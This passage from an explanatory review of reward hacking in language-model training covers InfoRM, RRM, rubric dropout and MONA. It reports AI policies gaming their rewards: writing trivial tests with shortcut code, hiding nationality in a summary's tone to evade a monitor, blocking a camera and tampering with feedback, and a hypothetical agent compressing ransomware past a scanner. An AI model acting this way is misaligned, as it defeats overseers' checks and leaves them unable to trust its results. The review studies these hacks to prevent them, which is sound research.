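½(μ² + τ² − 1 − ln τ²)

The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and τ = 1 for every answer, but the number is then pure noise. For the number to carry information, μ or τ must differ from those values for some answers. This raises the penalty, so training moves them away from those values only if the prediction improves enough to outweigh the increase.

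In a simulation, a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters, and the researchers flipped 25% of its labels. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's reward kept rising while its score from the simulated rater fell, whereas both kept rising with InfoRM. On real preference data about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answers to those of an ordinary policy in 54.5% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 12.0%. Against an ordinary policy with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%.

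However, the bottleneck only discards information that doesn't help predict preferences. If raters favour long answers, length does help, and a single number is enough to encode it. For this reason, Li and colleagues object that InfoRM can't guarantee that it will remove any particular bias. GPT-4's verdicts can't establish whether InfoRM removes length bias, because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers.

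In a 2025 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues use the same representation to detect hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that hacked answers lay far from the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. If m and C are the mean and covariance of those earlier answers' representations, the squared distance of an answer s is

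D² = (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)

The method penalises large distances during training. It also tracks the share of answers beyond a distance that fewer than 1% of the earlier answers should exceed, and a share well above 1% is a warning sign. But GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, so the method may miss tricks that GPT-4 doesn't recognise.

### Mismatched training pairs

RRM changes the training data instead of the reward model. For each prompt, Liu, Xiong and colleagues take its two answers and four answers to two other prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs:

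| Answers written for this prompt | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | the original preference |
| One | 8 | the answer written for this prompt wins |
| Neither | 6 | tie |

Suppose that 60% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones use bold type, independently. Among original pairs in which only one answer uses it, that answer wins 86% of the time. In the eight mixed pairs, the answer with bold type wins half the time, because a rejected answer now beats other prompts' preferred answers. Over all 15 pairs, counting a tie as half a win, it wins 53% of the time, so bold type hardly predicts the label any more.

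With this data, a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. A policy trained on its preferences won 52.49% of comparisons on AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark that adjusts for length, compared with 33.46% for a policy trained on an ordinary reward model's preferences. Both policies were trained with DPO, which uses a fixed set of compared answers, so they had less opportunity to find weaknesses in the reward model than a policy in a long reinforcement learning run.

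The added pairs also don't rule out a reward model that favours bold type. The model could give every on-topic answer a large bonus, with a little extra for bold type, and give off-topic answers nothing. This would fit all 14 pairs, but the model would still favour bold type whenever both answers were on topic, as they usually are during policy training.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, measured how little a prompt can matter. When they replaced the prompts in a strong reward model's own training data with random ones, the reward gaps between answers stayed centred on their original values. They split each gap Δr into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part Δr₂, which they find by solving

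average over prompts of σ(Δr − Δr₂) = ½

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two answers. Suppose the reward gap between the answers is 3 with the real prompt and 2 and 1 with two others, all equally weighted. Then the prompt-free gap, Δr₂, is 2, and only 1 of the 3 points depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues train first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and return the rest to the pool for later. They report that this improved both the reward model's performance on new data and the policies trained with it.

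### Deciding which features are spurious

ODIN and the method from Li and colleagues can remove only features that the designers have named, and a policy may learn to exploit others. RRM and the prompt-free split need no such list because they give less weight to whatever doesn't depend on the prompt. But dependence on the prompt is a poor guide to whether a feature is spurious. Sycophancy depends on what the user said in the prompt, so neither method targets it. Both methods also give less weight to clear writing and correct arithmetic, which are good whatever the prompt.

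*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and creates training pairs that differ in one of them. It labels pairs that differ mainly in other ways as ties. Nobody has to list the spurious features, but the method depends on the model identifying the real qualities well enough.

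Length and formatting can also be part of an answer's quality. A hard question may need a long answer, and a comparison of several drugs may be clearest as a table. If a reward model's representation held no information about which of two answers was longer, the model couldn't identify which one had obeyed a request to be brief. Leaving out something that people want also makes a reward hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. ODIN lost only 0.9 points in accuracy, but the test counts the raters' own taste for length as correct, so it doesn't measure how much real quality the model stopped rewarding. When a feature reflects both real quality and raters' taste, Frankel and Kartik's result supports reducing its weight rather than removing it.

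Policies may be quickest to exploit the features that are hardest to separate from quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to the judge in each of eight training set-ups, such as a bonus for certain words, a set format or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit six of these biases, starting between steps 68 and 478. The feature exploited earliest was about equally common in good and bad answers at the start of training. For the feature exploited latest, the odds that a good answer contained it were only about half those for a bad one. Features that often appear in good answers probably become more common as the answers improve, before the policy starts to exploit them.

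### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric replaces a single overall score with criteria that a judge marks as met or not. If criterion k has weight w_k and the verdict s_k is 1 or 0, the reward is

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The judge can apply the criteria wrongly, or the criteria can omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models checked the judges' verdicts.

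Every 25 steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to its judge. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion.

The strong judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. When the panel compared medical answers, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts if it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% if it did not. On a seven-point scale, the policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. However, overall quality fell less when training used the strong judge (0.95 points) than when it used the weak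 one (2.26 points).

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is what rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for containing something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it could be wrong, so a policy gains by adding material. The evidence is correlational, with one training run per set-up, and the judges without a rubric were also language models. Better rubrics do seem to help, though. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which policies scored 35.9 on the medical benchmark HealthBench when the rubrics' writers had reference answers, and 32.0 when they didn't.

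### Rubric Dropout

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics omitted the same things at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, deliberately omit different things each time:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge marks every criterion for each.
2. The software leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, but keeps at least three.
3. It computes all 16 rewards from the remaining criteria, so the answers stay comparable.
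4. At the next training step, it makes a new random selection.

The reward is the same weighted average as before, over the criteria that remain. Under a fixed rubric, a superficial trick, such as opening with a neat summary to satisfy "well-organized", raises the reward at every step. With dropout, the trick adds nothing to the reward when its criterion is missing, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well on the remaining criteria.

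Suppose that two answers each have a weighted score 3 points above average, one because a trick satisfies a single criterion with weight 3 and the other because it meets three criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both advantages fall to 1.5 points on average. The standard deviation is 1.5 for the first answer and about 0.87 for the second, so the training signal is noisier for the trick. Dropout may therefore slow the learning of the trick, but this argument gives no reason to expect the trick to stop being rewarded, and Yang and colleagues offer the argument only as an intuition.

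They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on new questions with separate rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, provided the "gold" score. The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's score minus Claude's. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. These are averages over steps 400 to 600:

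| Criteria left out | Medical: gold score | Medical: gap | Science: gold score | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 57.4% | 29.5 |

The science result is more convincing. Without dropout, answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. With half the criteria left out, the largest gains were on criteria that required substance. For example, the share of requested comparisons that Claude accepted rose from 41.9% to 55.9%.

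The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers ran nearly every set-up only once, but they ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. Its gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run shows a gain, of 3 points. The larger model scored slightly lower with 60% of the criteria left out than with the full rubric.

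Random omission also works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out whole groups. This raised the reported gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain comes from one of two pairs of runs in the medical set-up. In the other pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

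Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria left out. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more, since even the policy without dropout reached 67.5% at that point. The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric visible, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. In all four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

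Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Yang and colleagues' results don't show whether it reduces errors or padding that no criterion covers, because Claude also graded against rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, but someone has to notice those faults first.

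## Rewards that do not depend on an action's later results

The methods for length, style and rubrics concern the score of a single answer, but an agent takes many steps to finish a task. Training normally gives the earlier steps credit for rewards that arrive later. This teaches the agent to plan, but it can also reward an early step just for making a later evaluation easier to fool. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests earns more reward by writing easy ones. This agent changes the evaluation itself, whereas Lang and colleagues' assistant exploited a rater who saw only part of what happened.

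In multi-step reward hacking, at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and neither is enough alone. Overseers can penalise such a strategy only if they notice it, and each step may look harmless. In January 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a remedy that doesn't depend on overseers noticing the strategy.

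### Two objectives for the same task

At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · r_{t+2} + … up to the last step

Here r_t is the reward for the current step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_t + A_t

Leaving out the later rewards makes the optimisation myopic, or short-sighted. An agent trained only on r_t would have no reason to prepare for later steps. The overseer's approval, A_t, gives it one. The overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

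Suppose that an agent first writes tests and then writes code. The overseer scores the tests by how useful they look, and the code earns the share of those tests that it passes. A shortcut here is a program that always returns the same answer:

| Tests | Code | Score for tests | Score for code | Total | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Real solution | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 70% |
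| Thorough | Shortcut | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Trivial | Real solution | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Trivial | Shortcut | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10% |

Ordinary training favours the highest total score, so it teaches the agent to write trivial tests and a shortcut. MONA compares only the scores for the current step. Thorough tests score 0.6 and trivial ones 0.5, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. With thorough tests in place, the real solution scores 0.7 and the shortcut 0.1. The MONA agent gets a lower total score but solves the problem.

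The selection pressure on trivial tests also differs. If the agent writes trivial tests half the time and then always picks the better-scoring code, writing trivial tests has a covariance of −0.025 with the first score and +0.075 with the second. Ordinary training adds the two and so favours trivial tests, while MONA uses only the first. To stop the hack under ordinary training, the overseer would have to score thorough tests more than 0.3 higher than trivial ones. Under MONA any preference for thorough tests is enough, but an overseer who slightly preferred trivial tests, perhaps because they are easier to read, would lead a MONA agent to the same hack.

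### The path that MONA cuts

A causal influence diagram represents actions, situations and rewards as points, with arrows from causes to effects. In the example, two paths lead from the first action to a score:

- writing tests → the tests → the score for the tests
- writing tests → the tests → the score for the code

An agent has an incentive to control something if its action affects that thing, which in turn affects a reward that training uses to judge the action. Under ordinary training, both scores count towards the first action, so the agent has an incentive to write tests that raise the second score, which is for the code. Under MONA, the tests still affect the code's score, but training no longer uses that score to adjust how the agent writes tests. The software splits each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval and runs an ordinary training algorithm.

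The MONA paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a bad step look promising.

### Two earlier proposals

An action might also tamper with its own approval, for example by altering the recorded score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the overseer gives feedback on the other. Training then makes only the action that received feedback more or less likely.

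Suppose that an agent can fetch an apple, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0 but which adds 10 to the score the agent receives. It chooses each half the time. If the agent is scored on the action it carries out, pressing earns 10 and fetching earns 1. If it is instead scored on a second action, sampled independently and not carried out, the button adds an average of 5 to the score for either choice. Fetching then earns 6 and pressing earns 5, so training favours fetching, as the overseer intended.

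Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average training update if it adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. If the button raised only the ratings of button-pressing, pressing would earn 5 and fetching would earn 1, so the defence would fail.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. The return is the true reward per episode:

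| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. The agent trained with the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval. Agents trained with it tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. However, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumed a very good overseer. Most of the results are averages of only two runs.

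Before MONA, Farquhar had worked with Carey and Everitt on a more general idea, published in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). It concerns parts of the world that an agent shouldn't use as a means to an end, such as a user's political beliefs. They call such a part delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a harmless default action.

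In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river. Ordinary training teaches it to push the person and take the short path. Under the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still standing there. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

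Decoupled approval is a special case of the general method in which the delicate part is the mechanism that produces the feedback. The general method requires someone to specify the delicate part and estimate what would have happened to it otherwise, which usually takes a simulator. MONA requires neither, because it cuts every path through later rewards, including the harmless ones.

Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. In a simulated recommendation service, Farquhar and colleagues slowed the drift in users' tastes but couldn't stop it, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

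### Experiments with code and loan applications

In MONA's coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a solution. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The solution's reward was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The team trained ten policies with each method, used the same scores for both methods, and measured true quality with separate tests.

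After about 500 training steps, the ordinary policy was hacking. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA policy called Python's sorting function. The ordinary policies earned more reward, but the MONA policies did better on the separate tests.

The set-up made this hack attractive. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the code, and the length penalty typically subtracted between 0.2 and 1 point, while passing every test earned 1 point. The team also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. The result is therefore good evidence that MONA can stop a hack that ordinary training teaches, but it doesn't show how often coding agents would learn such a hack. MONA removed the policy's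 reason to write trivial tests but gave it no reason to write varied ones, because the overseer ignored coverage.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a policy that relied only on finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

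The ordinary policies scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to describe English applicants, who were to be rejected according to the data, in a more negative tone than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the team changed only the nationality in an application, these policies did much worse. The MONA policies scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The team ran each method five times.

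In one experiment, the ordinary policy still hid nationality in its tone when the team accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead of penalising them, so the monitor wasn't the reason for the hidden code. The team suspects the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Some developers keep a model's private reasoning out of the reward so that training does not shape it.

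A third experiment with language models was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. The team expected this training to teach two bidders to collude over a series of auctions, but the bidders tried colluding only for a while and then went back to competing.

### The gridworld and a 2026 extension

The third published environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Blocking the camera belongs to the most serious of Wang and colleagues' four levels of reward hacking, in which a policy tampers with the tools, tests or sensors used to score it.

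The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 points for each step. A second box is therefore worth up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50. To set the approval, the team calculated how well an agent that pushes in only one box would do from each position, and in some runs they added random noise.

With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did what the team intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. The team also started one set of runs from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

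Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the team's code and tested approval from a less reliable overseer. Heath took the figures for the first two rows from the team's released results and did not repeat those training runs:

| Training | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
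| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath built the learned approval by training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, then subtracting the second prediction from the first. The agent didn't hack, but it rarely did the task either. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most of the set-ups only once. The agent may have learned too little to be able to hack, so the experiment leaves open whether MONA works with an overseer that has to learn what to approve, which is the case that matters most in practice.

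### What the approval may depend on

MONA protects against multi-step hacks only if the approval doesn't itself depend on the action's later results. The team tested this with the loan applications by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval for the summary. The policy couldn't influence its own later decisions, but it learned to sway the frozen model through the summary's tone, and the hack returned.

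The team describes a range of options, from the safest to one that offers no protection:

| Source of the approval | Steps that can earn it |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Those the overseer could make use of |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Those whose purpose the overseer understands |
| A better predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor foresees |
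| The overseer finishes the task, and the result counts | Also those that steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Also any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

The team expects the second option to be right in many cases. The third has a less obvious risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

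This conflicts with a defence proposed by Liang and colleagues, which shows overseers the simulated results of an answer so that they aren't fooled by flattery or false promises. That can expose a trick within one step, but it also rewards earlier steps for producing results that look good. The MONA team prefers to judge steps in advance and to deal with single-step tricks in other ways.

### What MONA gives up

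An overseer can't approve a plan if nobody can see its value. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move. In Go, this would be a loss with no compensating benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. The MONA team replies that when the reward is flawed, a high-scoring plan that people don't understand may be either brilliant or a hack, and they may be unable to tell which.

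The MONA paper also argues that the agent can still surpass its overseer, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. It proves that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn from then on, the MONA policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. But this result is about measured reward, which can be flawed. If the approval perfectly predicted the best possible score under a flawed reward, MONA would learn the same hacks as ordinary training.

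Hacks within a single step also remain possible. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A single reply can also be sycophantic. The team answers that such hacks are usually easier to detect, and that developers should make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. They admit that for very capable systems a safe step might have to be very short, and that nobody knows how short. Debate could help, and Uesato and colleagues mention it as one way to get better approval.

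Developers can also let the agent look several steps ahead, as in the gridworld. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and multi-step hacks more likely. In a version of the gridworld where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the agent could look further ahead without hacking when the hack was harder. In real tasks, however, developers won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes. Even a horizon of one step doesn't rule out hacking, since an agent may take the first step of a hack for some other reason, or may have learned to hack in earlier training.

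Much current research instead ties the credit for each step to the final result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method for working out which earlier steps deserve credit for a final reward. That should help agents learn, but if the final reward is flawed, it should also help them find the steps that made a hack succeed. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) recommends giving credit for individual steps only in combination with final success, because agents can exploit the step scores. The better choice depends on whether the final result or the overseer's opinion of each step is easier to fake. The final result is harder to fake when a program has to pass reliable hidden tests, but the case for MONA is stronger when the agent helps to produce the evidence for its own success.

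The MONA team did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to look for hacks and correct the reward, which works as long as people can spot the hacks. It could fail, in their example, with an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware. A scanner might catch the ransomware at first, but if the scanner's verdict is part of the reward, ordinary training can teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns nothing extra unless the overseer sees a benefit in it.
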